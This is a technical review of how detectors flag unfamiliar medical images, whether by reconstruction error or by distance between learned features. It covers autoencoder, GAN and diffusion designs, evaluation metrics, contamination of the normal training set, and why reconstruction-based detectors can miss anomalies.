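# Flagging unfamiliar medical images by reconstruction error and contrastive feature distance, and where these detectors fail

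## Deciding what the detector should flag

Out-of-distribution detection recognises inputs unlike the data a model learned from. In medical imaging, such a detector runs beside a diagnostic model and flags the images on which nobody should trust the diagnosis. A related task, unsupervised anomaly detection, looks for disease itself. A network learns what healthy anatomy looks like, and the detector treats anything different as suspect. Researchers build both kinds of detector in two main ways. The first measures how much a network's reconstruction of an image differs from the original. The second uses a network to turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and measures how far they lie from the features of ordinary images. Both methods can learn from ordinary images alone, which is their main appeal, because no hospital can collect examples of every kind of unusual image.

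A detector is needed because a diagnostic model produces an output for any image it receives. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, trained CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, on 78,468 chest images and then gave it X-rays of other body parts, including arms and children's hands. CheXnet labelled every one of them as lung disease. Such images can easily reach a lung model if a patient has several body parts X-rayed and someone mixes up the labels. If the software also sorts the reading queue by urgency, a mislabelled knee goes to the top and a patient with a collapsed lung waits longer. CheXnet had no way to reject an image, so its failure is unsurprising and serves as a baseline. The failure would matter less if the classifier's confidence dropped on unfamiliar images.

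Classifiers often remain confident on unfamiliar images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) introduces three medical benchmarks, one of them built around a classifier that names the instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When this classifier answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar video and 94% on video of robotic kidney surgery in pigs. A classifier has to fit every image to the labels it has, and the unfamiliar instruments mostly fell close to one label. Gutbrod and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards "grasper" for any tool that fits no other label. Disease can go unnoticed in the same way, as their dementia classifier gave nearly identical outputs for "cognitively normal" on familiar brains and on brains with stroke damage.

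### Three different jobs

A knee X-ray, a scan from a new machine and a disease missing from the training data are all unfamiliar, but a hospital would want to handle each differently.

Rejecting invalid inputs means catching files the model should never have received. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) includes both unrelated images, such as a wrist image sent to a chest model, and badly prepared ones, such as a blurred X-ray or one taken from the side when the model expects a frontal view. Badly prepared images are harder to catch, according to *DIAGNOSE* (2022), because a blurred or badly cropped image still shares some content with proper ones. In either case, someone has to find the right file or repeat the scan.

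When the scanner or population changes, the image is still valid and the medical question is the same. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer to study models that predict survival and recurrence. In one experiment, they trained the models on scans with slices 2 mm thick and tested them on scans with 2.5 mm slices, which look smoother and blurrier. Other experiments changed the exposure time, the tube current or the pixel spacing. Predictions generally got worse under the unfamiliar settings, though only modestly for overall survival.

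Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such scans at all. The later version of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for everyday photographs, counts images as familiar if their appearance has changed but their labels have not. It treats flagging them as an error, on the reasoning that a good model ought to cope with them. Gutbrod and colleagues want to keep the question of whether an image has changed separate from whether the model can cope with it, because medical training data are often too scarce to assume that it will. Their approach seems the safer default. Whether a flag on a 2.5 mm scan is useful depends on how well the protected model reads such scans, which has to be measured for each model.

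Finding unseen disease is the task where a miss can directly harm a patient. The image is valid and comes from a familiar scanner, but it shows a disease that was not in the training data. Cao and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier on ten findings and held back four others: enlarged heart, nodule, mass and collapsed lung. They then tested whether a range of detectors could pick out the images with the held-back findings. Across repeated trials, none was significantly more accurate than guessing, although many of the same detectors adequately detected wrong body parts and wrong views.

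A buyer who sees only a detector's average score may mistake sensitivity to scanner changes for sensitivity to disease. In a benchmark of microscope images of tumour tissue, Gutbrod and colleagues changed the cell type, species, scanner and laboratory all at once, and their top-ranked detector separated the new images almost perfectly. When only the cell type changed, its performance fell sharply. They conclude that the detector does well largely because it picks up changes in appearance.

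### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers sort unfamiliar inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. A near-OOD input is the same kind of image with unseen content, such as a chest X-ray showing a disease absent from training. A far-OOD input is a different kind of image, such as a chest X-ray sent to a retina model. For a dementia classifier that reads brain MRI, Gutbrod and colleagues use scans with strokes and tumours as near-OOD, and MRI of the heart and abdomen as far-OOD. They put scans of ordinary brains from an unfamiliar scanner in a separate class, "covariate-shifted in-distribution", because the images look different but the classifier's labels still apply.

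The borders are partly convention. A CT scan of the same patients keeps the same labels, so under a strict reading it belongs with the scanner changes. Gutbrod and colleagues class it as near-OOD anyway, reasoning that a model trained on MRI cannot be expected to read CT reliably. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) instead defines near-OOD as classes left out of training within one dataset, and far-OOD as images from any other dataset. Two papers can therefore report "near-OOD" results on quite different tasks.

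### From an image to a score

Both families of detector start with an encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning* (Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues, 2022) compresses a brain scan of 325,248 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) into 512 numbers. Each list is a point in what researchers call the latent space, where similar images should lie close together. A reconstruction method adds a decoder, a second network that turns the numbers back into a scan. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt scans match the originals as closely as possible. Because the list is so short, the networks have to rely on what ordinary brains have in common, and researchers hope they will therefore rebuild a tumour badly. A feature-distance method can omit the decoder and use the point's position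 in the latent space.

Either way the detector ends with a single number, the anomaly score, and a higher score means a less familiar image. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the idea behind the score in terms of probability. Let p+(x) be the density of normal images at the point x, roughly how common images like x are among normal ones. The anomalies are then the set

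A = {x : p+(x) ≤ τ},

where τ is a cut-off low enough that few normal images fall below it. A score such as −log p+(x) reverses the order, so that rare images score high. Reconstruction error and feature distance are practical stand-ins for this quantity, which nobody knows for real scans. The score ranks images. To turn the ranking into a decision, the hospital has to pick a threshold and flag everything above it, and the choice depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost.

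### Measuring how well the scores separate

Suppose a detector scores ten brain scans, four of which show a tumour.

| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | tumour | healthy | tumour | tumour | healthy | tumour | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen tumour scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten scans form 24 pairs of one tumour scan and one healthy scan. The tumour scan scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

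Average precision measures how free the list of flagged scans is from false alarms. It is the mean, over all tumours, of the share of scans from the top of the list down to that tumour that are tumours. Here the shares are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, and their mean is 0.77. Unlike the AUROC, average precision depends on how rare anomalies are. If each healthy scan were replaced by ten with the same score, the AUROC would stay at 0.83 but average precision would fall to 0.39. Papers that report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR or AUPRC) measure much the same thing, usually on test sets with a far higher proportion of anomalies than a clinic would see.

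The false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity is the share of normal images flagged when the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of anomalies. With four tumours, that means catching all four, so the threshold drops to 0.40. Two of the six healthy scans then raise a false alarm, a rate of 33%. Readers have to check whether a paper reverses the definition. Gutbrod and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and measure the share of foreign images that also pass. On the ten scans this gives 75%, because letting every healthy scan through means missing three of the four tumours.

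A model's own outputs can be a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. Wollek and colleagues used CheXnet's highest raw output as a sign of familiarity and got AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.79 on the three collections of unfamiliar X-rays, far too low for a clinic to rely on it to catch images such as knee X-rays. In Zhao and colleagues' survival benchmark, several detectors designed for classifiers scored below 0.5. One well-known method, the energy score, averaged 0.41, so it tended to rate the familiar CT scans as stranger than the unfamiliar ones. Much of the failure is probably because a survival model predicts risk over time and has no class confidence for these methods to use.

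Far-OOD inputs are usually easier to detect than near-OOD inputs, but not always. The single pre-trained detector of Abdi and colleagues averaged 0.83 on near-OOD and 0.94 on far-OOD across six medical datasets. On the COVID-19 images, however, it scored 0.89 on near-OOD and only 0.71 on far-OOD. "Far" reflects a person's judgment of how an input relates to the training data, which a detector's score may not match.

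### The normal set

All of these scores depend on the normal set, the reference images from which the detector learns what is familiar. "Normal" need not mean healthy. One international challenge in medical out-of-distribution detection used abdominal CT scans of patients over 50 referred for colonoscopy as its normal set. CheXnet's training data include pneumonia, so a detector that screens CheXnet's inputs should not flag pneumonia. A detector meant to find lung disease would be trained on only the healthy chest images from the same archive, so it should flag pneumonia.

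The detector also learns whatever else the normal images share. In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a reconstruction model on MRI scans of 653 healthy people from a single study, then tested it on slices from a tumour dataset made with other scanners and settings. Reconstruction error separated the tumour slices from healthy slices in the original study with an AUROC of 0.92, but it also separated the new dataset's tumour-free slices from those healthy slices with an AUROC of 0.84. Disease may account for a little of that second result, because the tumour-free slices came from patients with a tumour elsewhere in the brain. When the researchers pooled the tumour-free slices from both sources and tested how well the error identified slices with a tumour, the AUROC fell to 0.72. The model had learned what healthy brains look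 like in one study's scans, so a high error could mean that the brain was diseased or that the scan came from a different source.

Heer and colleagues tried to distinguish tumours from the effects of a new scanner. They reasoned that a tumour should produce large reconstruction errors in one place and a new scanner small errors everywhere, so they measured how evenly the error was spread over the image. This worked no better than the plain reconstruction error (AUROC 0.65).

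### When anomalies get into the training data

A normal set is supposed to contain no anomalies, and somebody has to make sure of that. Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI*, write the general case, following Ruff and colleagues, as a mixture:

D = (1 − η)·D+ + η·D−

Here D is the distribution of the training images, D+ that of normal images and D− that of anomalies, and η is the share of anomalies in the training set. Most brain MRI studies train only on normal images, which assumes η = 0. Training on an unsorted mixture, such as everything in a hospital archive, means accepting an η above zero, usually of unknown size. Papers call both settings "unsupervised". *Exploiting Structural Consistency of Chest Anatomy for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Radiography* (2024) points out that the label hardly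 fits normal-only training, because someone must first separate the healthy images from the rest.

The formula shows how contamination can make the detector miss anomalies. A tumour scan x would never occur among healthy brains, so its density under D+ is practically zero. In the contaminated training data, however, its density is about η·p−(x), where p− is the density of the anomalies. If the anomalies in the training data resemble one another, p− is high around them and η·p−(x) can rise above the cut-off, so the detector treats that kind of tumour as familiar. Scattered anomalies with little in common do less damage.

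In 2022, Behrendt and colleagues measured the effect by adding tumour scans to a training set of healthy brains. Their model's AUROC was 0.935 with no tumour scans, 0.889 with about 3%, 0.835 with 6% and 0.804 with 12%. It fell because the model had learned to reproduce tumours, as the reconstructed images showed. However, the added scans came from the same tumour dataset as the test cases, while the healthy scans came from elsewhere. The model may have learned that dataset's general appearance as well as its tumours, so the drop could be larger than a hospital's own labelling errors would cause.

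Other designs tolerate far more abnormal training images. The 2024 chest study introduced SimSID, a detector that rebuilds the features of each small patch of an X-ray from those of its neighbours. On one dataset, its AUROC stayed above 0.8 even when half of the training images were abnormal. Most patches of an abnormal X-ray are normal, so abnormal patches remain a small minority. Two competitors that start from pre-trained features also held up, while the performance of CutPaste, which learns from artificial defects, dropped sharply. How clean a normal set must be therefore depends on the detector.

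Cleaning the set during training is possible but imprecise. Every five rounds of training, Behrendt and colleagues removed the scans whose error exceeded the average by a fixed factor, between 1.3 and 1.5. Detection improved notably at 6% and 12% contamination. However, the procedure discarded more healthy scans than tumour scans at every setting, and some of the discarded scans looked unusual only because the people scanned were old. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their scores to filter the set. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) tracks how closely each example matches its reconstruction early in training, and needs no estimate of η. Any filter that removes rare examples may also remove rare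 but healthy scans.

### Age, site and other context

Being rare is not the same as being abnormal, and Behrendt and colleagues account for this difference in their 2026 review, which sorts anomalies into point, collective and contextual types. A point anomaly is a single item that stands out, such as one scan with a tumour among healthy ones. A collective anomaly is a group of items that is abnormal together, such as the voxels that make up a lesion, any one of which might pass as ordinary tissue. A contextual anomaly is abnormal only in certain circumstances. For example, enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, are ordinary at age 80 but suspicious at 30.

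Ruff and colleagues write the density of normal images as p+(x), or as p+(x | t) when it depends on some circumstance t, here the patient's age. If the normal set contains only young volunteers, large ventricles have almost no density, and the detector falsely flags healthy old people. Adding healthy old people to the set prevents these false alarms, but a detector that doesn't receive the patient's age then misses a 30-year-old with the ventricles of an 80-year-old, because it compares every scan with all ages at once. Catching that case requires either a model that takes age as an input or a separate reference group for each age band.

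*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a large comparison of methods, found that every algorithm marked more normal tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger people, and rated male brains as more anomalous than female ones. The bias generally shrank as the algorithms got better.

Site is also a context, because each hospital's scanner gives images a distinct look. The normal set needs healthy scans from every site the detector will serve, covering the full range of ages at each. If all the older volunteers come from one hospital, the detector has no examples of how an old brain looks on another hospital's scanner.

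## Building a score from reconstruction error

A reconstruction detector uses a network trained to rebuild normal images. It rebuilds the test image, subtracts the result from the original pixel by pixel, and reduces the differences, called the residual, to a single number. In *AutoQC-Bench*, Pan, Sonneck and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to screen microscope images for quality. They trained a model on 8,233 acceptable images of migrating white blood cells, then tested whether it could flag air bubbles, contamination, bad lighting and loss of focus, none of which were in its training data.

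Let x be an image with d pixels, z = E(x) the encoder's short code for it, and x̂ = G(z) the image that the decoder rebuilds from the code. For N normal training images, training usually minimises the loss

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − G(E(xᵢ))‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all pixels. After training, the networks stay fixed, and the anomaly score of a new image is its mean squared error,

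s(x) = (1/d) ‖x − x̂‖².

The score assumes that the model reconstructs normal regions well and abnormal regions badly. Training directly encourages the first, but nothing in L enforces the second because the training set contains no abnormal images. Researchers rely on the bottleneck, the short code, to prevent the model from reconstructing abnormal regions well, but this can fail when the network generalizes to features it has never seen. If both assumptions hold, the model replaces a lesion with plausible healthy tissue, which is called a pseudo-healthy reconstruction, and the residual is large where the lesion was.

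### A two-pixel example

Suppose each image has only two pixels, and they are equally bright in every normal image, as in (1,1), (2,2) or (5,5). Plotted with one pixel on each axis, the normal images lie on the diagonal line through the origin. One number is enough to describe any of them, so the encoder can take the average, z = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the decoder can return (z, z). This model rebuilds every normal image exactly, so each one gets a score of 0.

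For the abnormal image (3,1), the average is 2, so the model returns (2,2), the nearest normal image. The residual is (1, −1), and the mean squared error is (1² + (−1)²)/2 = 1. For any input (x₁, x₂), the score is ((x₁ − x₂)/2)². This depends only on the image's distance from the diagonal, so (50,50) scores 0 even if no training image was nearly as bright.

In the same example, an encoder that copied the first pixel, z = x₁, would also rebuild every normal image perfectly, but it would turn (3,1) into (3,3) and give it a score of 2. The score of an abnormal image therefore depends partly on which of many solutions with the same training loss the training reaches.

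### From a residual to one number

On real images, the mean is one way to summarise the residual. Pan and colleagues define two others, the largest single value and the largest average over any small patch. The best choice depends on the size of the anomaly.

Suppose a 64 × 64 pixel image has a lesion covering a 4 × 4 square, with a squared error of 0.25 inside the lesion and zero elsewhere. The mean over all 4,096 pixels is just under 0.001, so a healthy image with a squared error of 0.001 at every pixel would score slightly higher. The maximum separates the two images, at 0.25 against 0.001, but a single faulty pixel in a healthy image could also produce 0.25. If the score is instead the highest mean error of any 4 × 4 patch, the lesion still scores 0.25 and the faulty pixel only 0.016. The patch maximum works well here because the patch is the same size as the lesion. The mean is better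 suited to images that are unfamiliar all over.

Squared error also has a statistical reading, which Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, spell out. If the residual ε = x − x̂ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one in every pixel, then

−log P(ε) = (d/2) log 2π + ½ ‖ε‖².

Ranking images by squared error is then the same as ranking them by how improbable their residuals are. This holds only if errors vary equally for every kind of normal image, and they don't. When Goodge and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. To correct for this, they find the training images whose codes are closest to the test image's code and subtract the median error of those neighbours from the test image's error.

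### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

The model families differ in how they produce x̂. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies of brain scans. Nine used plain autoencoders, nine used variational autoencoders, four used generative adversarial networks and eleven used diffusion models.

The model described so far is a plain autoencoder, and its main setting is the size of the bottleneck. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compress each 64 × 64 image into a code of 16 numbers by default in *MedIAnomaly*, a comparison of thirty detectors on medical images. The plain autoencoder puts no other condition on the codes, so two similar brain images may receive codes that lie far apart, and a code between them may decode into something that resembles neither.

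The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, makes the latent space more orderly. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random sample from that range. The training loss has two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1)).

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. For one latent number it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 and grows when the mean μ moves away from zero or the variance σ² shrinks towards zero. This keeps the encoder from assigning each image a distant, precise code. The codes of different images overlap, so the decoder has to return sensible images throughout the region they share.

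The hope is that every code in that region decodes into something normal, so that the model cannot reproduce a tumour. But a decoder that receives overlapping codes tends to return a blurred average of the images they came from. The weight λ, which Cai and colleagues set to 0.005, controls this trade-off. The KL term usually affects only training, and the score is still the squared error. One variant multiplies each pixel's squared error by the gradient of the KL term at that pixel, so that a pixel scores high only if it is both badly reconstructed and responsible for an unusual code.

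### AnoGAN, f-AnoGAN and GANomaly

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can produce sharper images. A generator network turns random codes into images, and a discriminator network learns to tell those images from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both. If all the real images are normal, the generator learns to produce realistic normal images. However, a GAN has no encoder, so there is no direct way to find the code for a given test image.

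Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, solved this problem by searching. Their method, AnoGAN, was the first to use a GAN for anomaly detection. They trained it on a million small patches from retinal scans of healthy people. To score a new patch, AnoGAN starts from a random code z, compares the generated image with the patch, and adjusts z to bring the two closer. It repeats this 500 times with both networks fixed, reducing

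(1 − λ) Σ|x − G(z)| + λ Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|.

The first sum compares pixels, and the second compares f, the activations of an intermediate layer of the discriminator. These activations respond to textures and shapes that help distinguish real images from generated ones. The value after the last step is the anomaly score. Schlegl and colleagues set λ to 0.1 based on earlier experiments with face images. They found that the pixel term alone worked well and the discriminator features added only a little.

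In the two-pixel example, a search by squared distance would also turn (3,1) into (2,2). This search is a direct but slow way to find the closest normal image the generator can make. In *GANomaly*, Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018) measured about 7.1 seconds per small test image for AnoGAN. At that rate, a thousand patches from one patient would take about two hours.

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, replaced the search with a trained encoder. They first train a GAN on normal images, using a more stable variant called a Wasserstein GAN. They then freeze it and train an encoder E to find codes from which the generator can rebuild normal images. The encoder's loss is

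(1/n) ‖x − G(E(x))‖² + (κ/n_d) ‖f(x) − f(G(E(x)))‖²,

where n is the number of pixels, n_d the number of discriminator features and κ the weight of the feature term. The same two terms make up the anomaly score. Scoring now takes one pass through the networks, which makes real-time use feasible, according to Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*. They caution that the 2019 tests used small retinal images, whereas clinics work with full-width scans. Speed also has a price in principle. The search adapts to each test image, while the encoder's single guess may miss the closest match, and any such error adds to the score.

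GANomaly compares codes instead of images. An encoder turns the input into a code z, a decoder rebuilds the image from z, and a second encoder turns the rebuilt image into another code ẑ. Training combines a pixel loss, a loss on discriminator features and the distance between z and ẑ, with the pixel loss weighted 50 times as heavily as each of the others. The anomaly score is the sum of absolute differences between the two codes. Akcay and colleagues reason that an abnormal object leaves a trace in z, but the decoder cannot reproduce the object, so the trace is missing from ẑ.

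In one of their experiments, a model trained without the digit 2 could still produce a reconstruction of it that looked right, but the distance between the codes showed that the digit was unfamiliar. However, two images with the same code z always get the same score, because the decoder's only input is z and so ẑ depends only on z. With the averaging encoder from the two-pixel example, (3,1) and (2,2) both have the code 2, so the latent comparison cannot separate them, although their pixel errors are 1 and 0.

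Akcay and colleagues also rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1, using the minimum and maximum scores in the test set. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but a patient's rescaled score depends on who else is in the set. A clinic would have to fix the minimum and maximum in advance.

### Comparing structure or features instead of pixels

Pixel error compares images one pixel at a time, so it doesn't capture the patterns that pixels form together. AnoGAN's feature term addresses this weakness. Any reconstruction model can use a measure other than pixel error in its score, its training loss or both.

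Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two images. For windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂,

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)] · [(2σ₁₂ + c₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness. The second compares contrast and checks whether light and dark fall in the same places. Identical windows give 1, so the anomaly score is 1 − SSIM.

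Suppose a window contains fine stripes with values of 0.4 and 0.6, and the model returns a flat grey of 0.5. Every pixel is off by 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.01. If the model instead returns the same stripes, all brighter by 0.1, the mean squared error is also 0.01. With the usual constants for pixel values between 0 and 1 (c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009), the anomaly score 1 − SSIM is 0.92 for the lost stripes and 0.02 for the change in brightness. SSIM can therefore reveal a lesion that disturbs the texture of tissue without making it much brighter or darker. It is a poor choice for detecting a broad, even change in brightness, which a disease may produce.

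Perceptual loss passes an image and its reconstruction through a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and the score is the difference between their activations at a chosen layer. These activations respond to edges, textures and shapes, so the score is less sensitive to slight shifts in brightness than pixel error is, and more sensitive to changes in structure. The detector therefore depends on how well features learned from photographs describe an X-ray.

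Cai and colleagues trained and scored the same autoencoder with each measure. Compared with squared error, perceptual loss improved the ranking on six of seven datasets and worsened it on skin images, while SSIM improved it on four and worsened it on three. They changed the training loss and the score together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Abdi and colleagues isolated the effect of the score by applying two measures to the same reconstructions. A perceptual measure alone gave an average AUROC of 0.70 on near-OOD images. Adding pixel error raised it to 0.76 but made almost no difference on far-OOD images. Pixel error and perceptual features evidently capture partly different information about unseen disease.

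A third option is to rebuild the features themselves. A frozen network turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where particular patterns occur, and an autoencoder learns to rebuild the maps of normal images. The score is the squared error or the SSIM between the original and rebuilt maps. Cai and colleagues note that anomalies can stand out more in feature space than in pixel space, which makes them harder to rebuild. However, the maps lose fine detail, so small lesions are hard to locate, and the chosen layers favour anomalies of a certain size. The detector also produces no pseudo-healthy image for a radiologist to compare with the scan.

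### How diffusion models rebuild an image

Diffusion models rely on noise instead of a bottleneck to remove a lesion. During training, a computer mixes a normal image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The noise level t runs from slight to total, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, the mixture contains 0.95 times the image and 0.32 times the noise. At ᾱ_t = 0.1, the two weights are reversed. A network ε_θ receives the mixture and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

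x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. A detector instead adds noise to the test image, stopping partway so that some of the original signal survives. The noise should hide the lesion but leave the outline of the patient's anatomy. When the model removes the noise, it fills in the hidden parts with what it has learned from healthy images. The score is again the difference between the input and the result.

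The number of denoising steps largely determines the speed. The reconstruction model that Abdi and colleagues tested ran its network 100 times and needed 940 milliseconds per image. Pan and colleagues train their network to estimate the clean image directly and apply it only once, at a fixed noise level. They report that this shortcut did not affect detection.

### How much noise to add

If too little noise is added to the image, the lesion remains visible and the model reconstructs it along with everything else, so the detector misses it. Too much noise hides so much of the patient's anatomy that the model fills in different healthy anatomy, which causes false alarms. *Synomaly Noise and Multi-Stage Diffusion* (2024) describes the choice of noise level as a trade-off between precision and recall.

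In the two-pixel example, heavy noise could hide where on the diagonal the normal image (2,2) lay. The model might then return (3,3), which is also normal, but the error would be 1, the same as for the abnormal image (3,1).

In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), ordinary pixel-by-pixel noise at level 50 gave the most faithful reconstructions of healthy scans, with a mean absolute error of 0.013, but the AUROC was 0.435, worse than guessing. At levels of 250 and above, the reconstructions were less faithful but the AUROC reached 0.638. Choosing the noise level by reconstruction error on healthy scans would therefore have led to the worse detector.

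The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Pixel-by-pixel noise hides fine detail but is bad at hiding large features. If a lesion covers 20 × 20 pixels, averaging over its 400 pixels shrinks independent noise by a factor of 20, so the lesion's overall brightness remains easy to recover. Noise that varies in broad blotches does not average out this way. AnoDDPM, which Wyatt and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a blotchy pattern called simplex noise to hide lesions at lower noise levels. In the fetal study, simplex noise at level 50 gave the best AUROC, 0.708, but its error on healthy scans was 0.034, more than twice that of ordinary noise. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) reports that adjusting the coarseness and strength of the noise also improved detection on brain MRI and CT, and that similar settings suited both diffusion models and simpler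 denoising autoencoders.

Other designs try to remove the lesion without disturbing the rest of the image. One uses a classifier to guide the denoising towards a healthy image, and training that classifier requires some diseased examples. *Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2022) reported that weak guidance left tumours in place and strong guidance added artefacts. Patched diffusion, which Pan and colleagues found best for their microscope images, adds noise to one patch at a time and uses the noise-free surroundings as a guide. If a lesion extends beyond the patch, that guide will include part of the lesion.

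*OpenMAP-HIE* (Kan, Jones and Oishi, 2026) describes two methods that try to change only the suspicious areas of an image. AutoDDPM makes a first map of likely anomalies, then repaints only those areas and blends them into the original. THOR checks for anomalies repeatedly during denoising and restores healthy-looking areas from the input. Both depend on the intermediate maps, so a lesion missing from an early map may remain in the final image.

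Some recent detectors do not rely on a single noise level or a single final reconstruction. Kan and colleagues look for brain injury in newborns deprived of oxygen around birth, using scans that measure how freely water moves through tissue. They add noise to the scan at several levels and compare two predictions of that noise, one from a model of healthy brains and one from a version that also receives the patient's scan. They combine the differences with a geometric mean, which stays small if the difference is near zero at any level. They also keep only differences in which the scan shows less water movement than the healthy model predicts, because fresh injuries of this kind restrict it. A squared residual would count departures in both directions equally. The directional rule substantially improved localisation, but it limits the detector to one disease at one stage.

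Abdi and colleagues score an image without reconstructing it. They use the model's noise predictions, and how these change, over five steps of adding noise. This takes 55 milliseconds instead of 940, but it gives only a score for the whole image, so it cannot show where the anomaly is.

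## When the model rebuilds what it has never seen

A reconstruction detector can miss anomalies even when every training image is normal. The error on an unfamiliar image depends on how the model generalises, and a model that rebuilds images of new healthy patients well may rebuild a tumour just as well.

### Zero error at any distance from the data

The problem is easiest to prove for principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that compresses data by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. Let x be an image with d pixels, after subtracting the average training image, and let the columns of a matrix V be the k directions PCA keeps, with k smaller than d. These columns have length one and are at right angles to one another, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. PCA computes the code z = Vᵀx and rebuilds the image as x̂ = VVᵀx.

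Now take any list c of k numbers and form the image a = Vc, a mixture of the retained directions. Its reconstruction is

â = VVᵀ(Vc) = V(VᵀV)c = Vc = a,

so its error is exactly zero. Nothing in the proof limits the size of c. For any training image x, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x̂ − a‖²,

and the last term grows without limit as c grows. An image can therefore lie arbitrarily far from all the training data and still score zero. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, give this proof, which builds on work from 1988, and extend it to autoencoders made only of linear layers. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same plane as PCA, so it has the same blind spots.

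In the two-pixel example, the model keeps only the diagonal direction. If the brightest training image is (5,5), the image (100,100) is about 134 units from the nearest training image but scores 0, while (3,1) is only 1.4 units from the normal image (2,2) and scores 1. A PCA model that compresses 4,096 pixels into 16 numbers has the same weakness along the 16 directions it keeps.

### ReLU networks extrapolate

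Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A ReLU version of the two-pixel model could use the code z = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2) and return (z, z). It still rebuilds (100,100) perfectly, because the ReLU leaves 100 unchanged, just as it does 5. The ReLU helps only when the average of the two pixels is negative. If pixel values can be negative, the network turns (−100,−100) into (0,0) and gives that input a score of 10,000.

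A larger ReLU network works in a similar way. It is a linear function of its input as long as no unit switches on or off. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more switches, so the network keeps applying the same linear function and can reconstruct points outside that data.

Bouman and Heskes demonstrated this with small networks trained on two-dimensional data. They trained one network on 100 points scattered around a single centre and found an area well outside these points where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the area the points occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder matched less closely, which limited the problem but did not remove it. Networks trained on points along a curve, including a deeper one meant to follow the curve better, also reconstructed large areas outside the data almost perfectly.

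### Sigmoid networks fill the gaps between clusters

A sigmoid unit rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, which makes it hard for a network to rebuild points far outside the data. In the single-cloud experiment, a sigmoid network had low errors along the main direction of the cloud, but only as far as the cloud's ends. But when Bouman and Heskes trained it on two separate clouds, the error in a substantial area between the clouds was lower than for many of the training points.

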